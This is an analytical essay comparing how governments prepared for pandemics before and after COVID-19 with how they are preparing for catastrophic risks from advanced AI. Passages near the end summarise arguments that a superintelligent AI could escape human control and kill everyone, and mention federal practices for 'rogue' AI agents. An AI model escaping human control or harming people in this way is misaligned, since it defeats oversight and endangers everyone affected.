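The planners have reasonable defences. Experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016, said that it had too few staff to work through several scenarios for every risk, and that it aimed to build capabilities that could be adapted as events unfolded. George Osborne, the chancellor until July 2016, said that nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one, so the Treasury had no reason to plan for its cost.

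Hammond's defence would be stronger if the capabilities had existed. Osborne's defence is fair to the Treasury, but in 2017 ministers had at least raised the idea of asking many workers to stay at home. The general problem was also visible at the time. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies, but less consistently to prevent them. He made the point twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

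### Testing the Global Health Security Index

Britain ranked second, behind the United States, in the Global Health Security Index. But Hallett writes that the country was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy, which the government virtually abandoned when COVID-19 arrived.

Two countries are too few to test an index of 195 countries, so researchers compared scores with deaths across many countries. In one of the first comparisons, published in *Epidemiology & Infection* in 2020, Najmul Haider and colleagues found that countries with higher scores tended to have more reported deaths per million people up to 1 July of that year, though the correlation was weak (0.31). In a regression that included age, each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths, while the Index score had no significant association with deaths.

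Such comparisons are biased against well-prepared countries. High-scoring countries tend to be rich and to have old populations, and COVID-19 mostly kills old people. These countries also have the laboratories and registries to count the deaths. A country with poor laboratories gets a low score for them, and it reports few deaths from the virus because it seldom tests for it.

Correcting for these biases did not at first show that the Index predicted outcomes. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators used estimates of all infections and deaths, including unreported ones, in 177 countries up to September 2021. Age explained almost half of the variation in the share of infected people who died. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either infections or the fatality rate. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had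 fewer infections.

In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found a link, in *BMJ Global Health*. They started from estimates of excess deaths, which include those that doctors never attributed to COVID-19. For each country they then calculated how many deaths to expect if people of each age had died at the same rate as in a reference country, and divided the actual number by this. If *D* is a country's excess deaths, *n*ₐ the number of people in age group *a*, and *m*ₐ the death rate for that group in the reference country, the ratio is

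*D* ÷ Σ *n*ₐ*m*ₐ

If two countries have equal populations and equal excess deaths, but the age structure of one would lead us to expect twice as many deaths, its ratio is half the other's and it has done better. Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher Index scores had lower ratios after adjusting for income (coefficient −0.21, 95% interval −0.35 to −0.08).

This is the fairest comparison of the three for deaths, but the result disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the WHO or *The Economist* instead of those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Several of the researchers had worked on the Index. The strongest association was with the part of the score that covers a country's "risk environment", such as political stability and public confidence in government. The coefficient was −0.30 for that part and −0.09 for the ability to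 detect outbreaks. Stable, well-governed countries may therefore have coped better regardless of their plans.

On balance, the studies suggest that the kind of preparedness the Index measures helped at most a little. They cannot show that preparedness is useless, because Britain would have received credit for having an influenza strategy, however poor, and for holding an exercise, even if no one acted on it.

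### Too little preparation, or the wrong kind

Neglect and planning for the wrong kind of virus each explain part of the British failure, and the exercises help to separate the two. Extra hospital staff, protective equipment and support for care homes are useful against almost any severe respiratory disease. Officials had been told about weaknesses in these areas since 2003, in exercises on both influenza and coronaviruses, and their failure to finish much of the work was neglect. But acting on every lesson from Exercise Cygnus would not have given Britain mass testing or large-scale quarantine, because officials had designed the exercise around a virus whose spread nobody would try to stop.

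"The wrong pandemic" is therefore a slightly generous verdict. Cygnus had shown that Britain was not ready for a severe influenza pandemic either.

The unwritten briefing on South Korea is stronger evidence for the view that societies neglect catastrophes than the missing test centres are. The briefing would have cost very little, and Davies had commissioned the exercise because of the South Korean outbreak. The test centres would have been expensive, and a government that did not expect to need them had a reason not to build them.

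Officials called pandemic influenza the government's highest risk and planned for up to 820,000 deaths, far more than COVID-19 caused. This estimate did not lead them to take excessive precautions. They treated the deaths as unavoidable, so they made plans for mortuaries. This record complicates the view that officials exaggerated the danger.

The view that dread and neglect go together fits better, but the next emergency was usually what displaced pandemic work, not a more frightening disease. Ebola delayed Exercise Cygnus, for example, and Brexit then delayed work on the exercise's lessons. The focus on influenza followed expert opinion, and a new coronavirus is hardly less frightening than influenza.

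This also weakens the evidence from budgets. Spending on influenza was reasonable at the time, since influenza alone was estimated to cause $500 billion in losses a year. But it counts as pandemic preparedness in the accounts, so someone comparing only totals would credit Britain with protection against a coronavirus that it did not have. To discover that gap in 2019, they would have had to ask how many people the country could test in a day.

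## Whether living through a pandemic ended the neglect

By mid-March 2020 South Korea could test about 15,000 people a day for the coronavirus, while Britain, which has more people, was testing about 5,000. South Korea owed much of this lead to its MERS outbreak five years earlier. If living through a disaster ends neglect, South Korea should be the best example, and the countries that suffered most from COVID-19 should now be well prepared for the next pandemic.

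### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a businessman came home to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS and visited several clinics and hospitals before a doctor diagnosed him. The virus spread through crowded emergency rooms and infected 186 people, of whom 38 died. The government refused to name the hospitals for more than two weeks. President Park Geun-hye's approval rating fell to 29%. The National Assembly amended the law on infectious diseases within two months of the first case, and more changes followed.

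| Problem in 2015 | Change | Use in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators had no quick way to approve companies' tests | Emergency approval, introduced in 2016 | First test approved on 4 February, with fewer than 20 known cases |
| Contact tracers relied on patients' memories | Power to obtain phone locations, card payments and camera footage | Tracers reconstructed patients' movements |
| The government kept the affected hospitals secret | A duty to publish where patients had been | Phone alerts listed the places and times |
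| Infectious patients waited in emergency rooms | Separate screening areas and more isolation rooms | About 600 screening clinics, some of them drive-through |

In December 2019 officials also practised with a scenario in which a South Korean family caught an unexplained pneumonia on a trip to China. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases, they met more than 20 companies at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop a test. The United States had found its first case at almost the same time as South Korea, but by mid-March South Korea had run about 290,000 tests and the United States about 60,000, which meant South Korea had run some 30 times as many per person. A large outbreak in the city of Daegu peaked at 909 new cases on 29 February, and two weeks later the country was finding fewer than 100 a day, without a national lockdown.

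About 900 South Koreans died of COVID-19 in 2020, or 17 per million people, compared with roughly 1,100 per million in Britain. The MERS reforms should not get all the credit for that difference, because Japan had no MERS outbreak and tested far less, yet recorded only about 27 deaths per million that year. The reforms clearly made testing faster, but it is much harder to say how many lives they saved.

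South Korea had mainly addressed the problems that MERS exposed. It ran short of masks and rationed them from March 2020. At one point more than 2,000 patients in Daegu were waiting for hospital beds, and some died at home. The phone alerts were so detailed that neighbours could identify patients, and officials published less after the country's human rights commission objected. Still, the new powers and tests worked against a virus that, unlike MERS, spread before people felt ill. This is some evidence against Krakovna's worry that lessons do not carry over.

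South Korea had learned less from SARS, which reached the country in 2003 but killed nobody there. The government founded a disease control agency the next year but was still unprepared for MERS. This suggests that governments make serious changes only after people die, but deaths are not always enough. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, nearly all in Ontario. Canada then founded a national public health agency and Ontario bought about 55 million N95 respirators, but most of Ontario's emergency supplies had expired by 2017. COVID-19 killed more than 15,000 Canadians in 2020.

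Taiwan is the other famous success. SARS killed dozens of people there, and the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about 1,000 people inside. Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics in 2004. On 31 December 2019 it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, and it recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. But Taiwan is an island, and New Zealand, which had almost no experience of SARS, also kept deaths very low by closing its borders.

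### The United States since 2021

Americans have learned from disasters before. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), a blog post by ASPR, the federal agency that runs the Strategic National Stockpile, traces preparedness laws passed in 2002 and 2004 to the September 11 attacks. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress combined many of those reforms in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act.

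The core provisions of that act expired in 2023, while COVID-19 was still killing Americans. On 24 November 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill to renew them (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). Congress had kept funding the main programmes, but the lapse left agencies and vaccine makers unsure of the rules for three years.

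The record on money is mixed. In 2021 the Biden administration wanted a large spending bill to include $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but Congress dropped that funding. Congress did pay for a bigger public health workforce, and the health department stockpiled more than 500 million N95s. In March 2025 the department tried to cancel about $11 billion in remaining pandemic-era grants, mostly to states, but a court blocked the cuts in the states that sued.

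The stockpile's regular budget for 2026 is $750 million, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. It was roughly $600 million before the pandemic, which killed more than a million Americans. Prices have since risen by more than a quarter, so the budget is about the same in real terms. Replacing the stockpile's N95s as they expire would cost about $106 million a year, a seventh of that budget, at $1 per mask and a shelf life of five years.

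In July 2026 the agencies themselves estimated that the country needs $53.3 billion over three years, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat. Most of the money would go to developing and buying vaccines, drugs and tests. Congress should be skeptical of the total, as with any agency's funding request. Even so, the administration that published the estimate was also making deep cuts to preparedness.

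Congress established a White House pandemic office by law, but the law did not keep it staffed. The office was created in December 2022, four years after the National Security Council closed its own pandemic unit. It had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), in a news digest from SEJ, a journalists' society. Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported that departures in the summer of 2025 had left nobody senior in the White House responsible for pandemics. The administration named a new head, Sara Brenner, in the summer of 2026, while an Ebola outbreak was growing in Africa. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group critical of the administration, then requested the office's plans because it could not tell which ones were in force.

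The government also cut support for mRNA technology, which had produced the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards of more than $700 million to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. President Trump ordered withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases told staff to remove references to biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

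The rise and fall in spending looks like the cycle of panic and neglect, but fading attention cannot explain the cancelled vaccine contracts or the decision to leave the WHO. Those were deliberate decisions by people who remembered the pandemic well and resented how health officials had handled it. Similar backlashes followed the false alarms of 1976 and 2009, but this one followed a pandemic that had killed millions. The usual account of the cycle omits the possibility that a disaster will make preparedness unpopular.

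### Britain after the Inquiry

Britain has made slow progress. Hallett's first report made ten recommendations in July 2024, and all four UK governments replied by her deadline of January 2025. The table summarises seven of the recommendations and what the UK government has done about them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* lists the recommendations in full.

| Recommendation | What the UK government did |
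|---|---|
| One cabinet-level committee for emergencies, chaired by the prime minister or deputy | Set up a committee in July 2024, with a less senior minister in the chair |
| End the system in which one department leads on each risk | Kept the system, but made the Cabinet Office joint leader for the largest risks |
| Stop relying on a single worst-case scenario | Promised to start reviewing its method in late 2025 |
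| One UK-wide strategy for all major emergencies | Declined, then published separate plans |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Held one in autumn 2025 |
| Publish findings within three months of an exercise | Promised the full report for winter 2026 |
| An independent statutory body for preparedness | Did not agree to create one |

Hallett had called the independent body the most important of her ten recommendations, according to Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. It would have assessed the country's readiness from outside government, and might have noticed that officials had not finished acting on most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. Ministers have some reason to keep the departments in charge. The Cabinet Office argues in *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) that the energy department,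 for example, knows the electricity industry better than any central unit could. That is a reason not to move the work to a central unit, but it doesn't explain why nobody independent should check it.

The same update marks the first recommendation as "closed", even though the committee's chairman is not the person Hallett asked for. Officials closed one other recommendation, on regular reports to Parliament. Officials once described unfinished work on Cygnus as "taken forward", so outsiders have good reason to check what "closed" means. The government's progress dashboard, which the Cabinet Office last updated on 27 November 2026, now makes this easier.

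Exercise Pegasus, the national exercise of 2025, corrected several faults of its predecessors. Participants spent three days in September and October on the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Cygnus had started too late in its fictional outbreak for anyone to practise containment. Pegasus also involved thousands of people and every government department, and HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* calls it the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The scenario was neither influenza nor a repeat of COVID-19. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can paralyse people.

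Ministers promised to publish the full report more than a year after the last day of the live exercise, 30 October 2025. They could say that the exercise had not ended, because a final phase on recovery was planned for the summer of 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026). Even counting from that phase, a report in winter would miss Hallett's three-month limit.

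On 25 March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy, which had assumed that nobody could contain a pandemic. The new *Pandemic preparedness strategy* draws on early findings from Pegasus and sets goals for 2030. Officials had also begun to plan for diseases according to how they spread, starting with respiratory infections, rather than for one named virus. The strategy comes with about £1 billion for health protection, less than a tenth of what Britain spent on protective equipment between February and July 2020. Pharmacy Business's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* reports that ministers are also drafting a law to cover all kinds of pandemic. The government has a ten-year partnership with Moderna, whose American contracts the Trump administration cancelled.

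This is real learning, but it took six years. The Inquiry did not publish its report on testing and tracing until November 2026. South Korea, by contrast, changed its law within two months of its first MERS case. A pandemic of COVID-19's size affects every part of the state, so a thorough inquiry will be slow, and public alarm will have faded by the time it reports.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, the first of its kind. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against it and 11 abstained. The United States, which was withdrawing from the WHO, did not take part.

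The agreement has not come into force because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that come from studying them. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will get vaccines in return for samples and genetic sequences. The agreement sets a target of 20% of participating manufacturers' production for the WHO to distribute during a pandemic, with at least half of it donated. The annex has to specify who must share what, through which laboratories and databases, and on what terms.

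Negotiators were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing by May 2026. In September they were still discussing how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether to exclude influenza, which has had its own sharing arrangement since 2011 (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). That month one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). After that, 60 countries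 must ratify the agreement.

Other reforms have gone further. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected them. A new World Bank fund for preparedness raised about $2 billion in its first two years. That is much less than the $10 billion a year that a G20 panel proposed in 2021, but no such fund existed before COVID-19.

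### Would a warning shot change minds about AI?

Some people who worry about AI hope that a smaller disaster will come first and persuade governments to act. In *Pandemic ethics*, written in March 2020, Anders Sandberg asked whether COVID-19 would be a warning shot for worse pandemics or a dud. He argued that people rarely prepare for what they have never seen, but that a bad enough disaster can make them say "never again", as when medical atrocities in the Second World War led to new rules on research.

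Sandberg also cited evidence that experience can mislead. After the Midwestern floods of 1993, house prices did not change where people already expected a flood about once a century, but did change where people had thought themselves safer. People who come through the edge of a hurricane unharmed may think they have survived the worst of it and be slower to evacuate next time. COVID-19 gave many people a similar experience, since about 99% of those infected survived.

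His forecasts have held up fairly well. He expected people to accuse decision-makers of wrecking the economy whether or not the restrictions worked, and to blame any failures on whatever they already disliked, such as austerity, regulation or globalisation. The American backlash fits this. He also feared that the world would simply forget, as it largely had after 1918. Britain's inquiry and the Pandemic Agreement are some evidence against this.

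Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI since the 2000s, was more pessimistic in 2022. He had urged people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run, particularly policy on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Few researchers do this work and little money depends on it. Soares argued that if governments would not ban it after a pandemic that some experts thought might have started in a laboratory, they were unlikely to restrain AI, where the commercial pressure is enormous and the danger is harder to explain.

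Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligent AI would leave no survivors to learn from it, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people could then blame something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. In their view, a shock mostly helps whoever has a plan ready. They point out that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

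The gain-of-function example has become weaker. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a pause on it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such work, but say there has been little or no international coordination. The order came five years after the pandemic began, from a president who believed the virus had leaked from a laboratory. The delay supports their pessimism about sudden awakenings, and the order fits their point about Iraq because it came from people who had already decided what the lesson was. The government had acted faster after smaller accidents in 2014, when it paused funding for some gain-of-function work within months of federal laboratories mishandling anthrax and finding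 forgotten vials of smallpox.

Critics replied to Soares that governments sometimes act sensibly with little or no disaster to prompt them, as when they fixed the Y2K bug, secured Soviet nuclear material after the Cold War and began tracking asteroids. Soares's defenders answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they did on those. This is reasonable, but it makes the pandemic record matter less, because someone who already thinks the problem is beyond any government learns little from another failure.

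A different reply is that AI could kill the politicians themselves, so once they understood the danger they would treat it like a threat of war. The pandemic is a partial test of this. COVID-19 put Boris Johnson in intensive care in April 2020 and Trump in hospital that October. Neither man's illness made preparedness a lasting priority, and the White House pandemic office emptied during Trump's second term. But both men recovered with excellent medical care, which would not save leaders from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

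The nuclear comparison is better evidence that governments can grasp a danger early. Physicists warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and his government was building one before anyone had seen a nuclear explosion. But Roosevelt responded to the danger by trying to get the weapon first. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed abolishing nuclear weapons but could not agree on how. A treaty limiting tests came in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Sandberg counts that crisis as a warning that partly worked. Three governments negotiated the treaty, far fewer than are still negotiating the pandemic annex.

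South Korea is the best evidence that a warning can work, but the cause of an AI accident might be harder to trace. Korean investigators could follow MERS from patient to patient, so they knew which emergency rooms had spread it and how secrecy had helped. Yudkowsky and Soares note that after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA engineers traced it to probable faults in the spacecraft and fixed them. They argue that AI developers cannot trace a system's bad behaviour to its cause in this way, and instead retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare. If that remains true, people may argue for years about what caused an AI disaster, as they still argue about where COVID-19 came from.

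## Whether AI catastrophe is being treated the same way

No AI catastrophe had occurred by December 2026, so the fair comparison is with pandemics in 2019, when experts had described a severe one at length but it had not yet happened. The same measures apply to AI, starting with what people fear.

### What the polls show

Americans are uneasy about AI. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

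This worry barely changed over a year in which AI improved greatly. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a difference that could be sampling error (Pew Research Center, 2026). Similarly, the Dutch bird flu surveys found that people still thought the disease was serious as news coverage declined. But AI is harder to forget than bird flu, since about one American in four uses a chatbot every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

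The partisan gap in concern about AI may be widening. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%, but it asked a different question, so the two polls can't establish a trend. The possible split still matters because President Trump has opposed a slowdown, and the backlash after COVID-19 showed how political resentment can undo preparedness.

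People who worry about AI may be thinking of something far short of a catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs, and majorities told Pew that it would put their personal information at risk. YouGov found in 2025 that roughly four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. But people can be concerned about a disaster without expecting it, as the Dutch were about bird flu.

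It is even less clear that fear of AI decides votes. AP-NORC let respondents call every goal important, and many did. Protecting workers scored about as high as human control, and majorities also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and grow the economy. Worried voters also had no obvious party to choose, since 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Data centres became prominent in major midterm races, but people can object to a data centre without having a view about catastrophe.

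Some leaders sound more alarmed than the public. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it and called for a G20 agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Ortutay and Sanders report that even the heads of companies building these models have called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. Before COVID-19, by contrast, business leaders didn't rank infectious disease among the ten most likely risks.

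### Spending on safety

Nobody publishes a full count of what the world spends on AI safety. Safety spending is also hard to separate from product spending, because research that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. The budgets of public institutes are easier to measure, and they are small. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, and Congress gave its American counterpart $10 million in 2024. The best-known estimate for research as a whole comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which put spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020.

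Far more money goes into building AI than into AI safety. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to a November 2026 Reuters report on the Bank of England's worries about AI borrowing. Even if safety spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, to $5 billion, it would be less than 2% of that amount.

A lopsided spending ratio doesn't prove neglect. A railway can be safe even if it spends far more on track and trains than on investigating accidents. For AI, there isn't even a rough official estimate of how much harm an extra dollar would prevent.

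The 2016 commission wanted $4.5 billion a year for pandemics, about 0.006% of world output, and governments did not provide it. The British institute's budget is about 0.002% of British output, and Britain spends more on its institute than most countries spend on anything similar. AI safety therefore seems to have started with at least as little funding, relative to output, as pandemic preparedness did.

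### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with a comparison to COVID-19. The disease posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit it. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

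American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could reasonably spend 5–10% of their income every year to avoid it, provided the spending was effective.

To allow for the possibility that it wouldn't, Jones models a single dangerous period, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. If people spend a share *x* of GDP on safety each year during that period, the risk is

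δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that fraction. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is a half, and the period lasts ten years. Jones sets α so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. With no weight on future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

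Jones also derives a simple test for when to spend nothing. Let *W* be the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. The rest of an average American's life, valued from ten years ahead, is worth about 120 years of consumption, so in the baseline case

*W* = 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6

Let ξ be the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and *T* the length of the dangerous period in years. Spending nothing is best if, approximately,

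ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worthwhile. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the total risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. The break-even risk is about 0.24%, calculated without the approximation and with the other baseline values unchanged.

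Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The table also shows two variations, one with a higher maximum risk and one that also counts a future population as large as today's.

| Version of the model | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs where zero is best | Runs where at least 1% is best |
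|---|---|---|---|
| Risk up to 2%, present generation only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk up to 2%, some weight on future people | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk up to 10%, present generation only | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The 8.1% averages very different results. The best budget is zero in a third of the runs and averages about 12% in the rest. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which run is closest to the truth, and the best budget for that situation may differ from 8.1%, the average of the best budgets.

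The weakest number in the model is ξ, the fraction of the risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. There is no evidence for its value, so Jones lets it range evenly from 0 to 99%, which makes safety spending fairly effective on average. That assumption may be far too generous. For the United States, 8.1% of GDP is about $2.3 trillion a year, and far too few people know how to do useful safety research to put that much money to good use. On the other hand, the formula doesn't allow for a few cheap measures that do unusual good, as a short briefing on South Korea's quarantine system might have done in British pandemic planning. Some safety work could therefore be worth funding even where the model's optimal spending is zero.

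The comparison with COVID-19 is also limited, because the 4% of GDP was the cost of responding to a disease that was already killing people, and some of it came from people staying at home out of fear. Jones concedes there is little sense that the amount was optimal. Before the pandemic, governments would not spend 0.006% of world output to prepare for one. If people treat AI as they treated COVID-19, they will spend heavily after the harm begins, which would be too late for an extinction risk.

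Jones's case for more spending survives most of these objections because actual budgets are so low. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion. Someone who thinks Jones overstates the value of safety spending a hundredfold might still support $2.9 billion a year, 290 times what Congress gave the American institute in 2024. The case would fail if the risk were too small or too hard to reduce, and then low spending on AI safety wouldn't be neglect.

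### Laws before the disaster

Three American states have passed safety laws for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises two of the laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the third.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
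| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The Illinois audits, the first that any state has required of large frontier developers, are the most promising part. They resemble the outside check that Hallett recommended for British pandemic planning, which ministers declined to create. Without such a check, a published framework is weak evidence of safety, just as Britain's high score on the Global Health Security Index was weak evidence of preparedness.

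The penalties are light. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. The reporting deadlines may also be too long. Britain's government expects that a major incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. A report that arrives after three days, let alone 15, might describe an incident that was already over. It would help investigators, as Korean records of MERS patients did, but it would come too late to help contain the incident.

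The federal government has done less than these states. In October 2026, federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with "rogue" AI agents (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on evaluating AI risks, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list with SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act as signs that policymakers are paying attention to loss of control. But AI executives believe regulation has no chance of passing at the moment, according to Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). In October, the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) urged the government to rebuild its own expertise.

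### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese announcement called it AI.

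People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly the two governments could reach each other. The United States and China began work on the AI channel before any comparable scare, which counts against the view that governments always wait for one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On 12 November the two countries were still developing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

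### Exercises for an AI emergency

No government appears to have held a national exercise in which people lose control of an AI system. Officials have held smaller exercises on related problems, mostly cyberattacks.

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a four-hour tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents, the federal government's first according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). More than 50 experts talked through a cyber incident in a system that used AI, and CISA used the exercise to develop a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. In July 2026 members of Congress took part in a war game about Taiwan that included AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

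*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks on a huge scale using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had funded. Ministers could at least put pressure on its developer. In the second round, they lost that leverage when a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download.

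The officials had problems that pandemic planners would recognise. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed a threshold beforehand. They didn't know how exposed their countries' infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. This left the players worse off than health officials, who usually have laboratories that can examine a virus.

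At most 60 officials took part in the three sessions combined, compared with more than 950 people in Exercise Cygnus. But the officials were senior, and because the lessons were specific, it is easier to check whether anyone acts on them.

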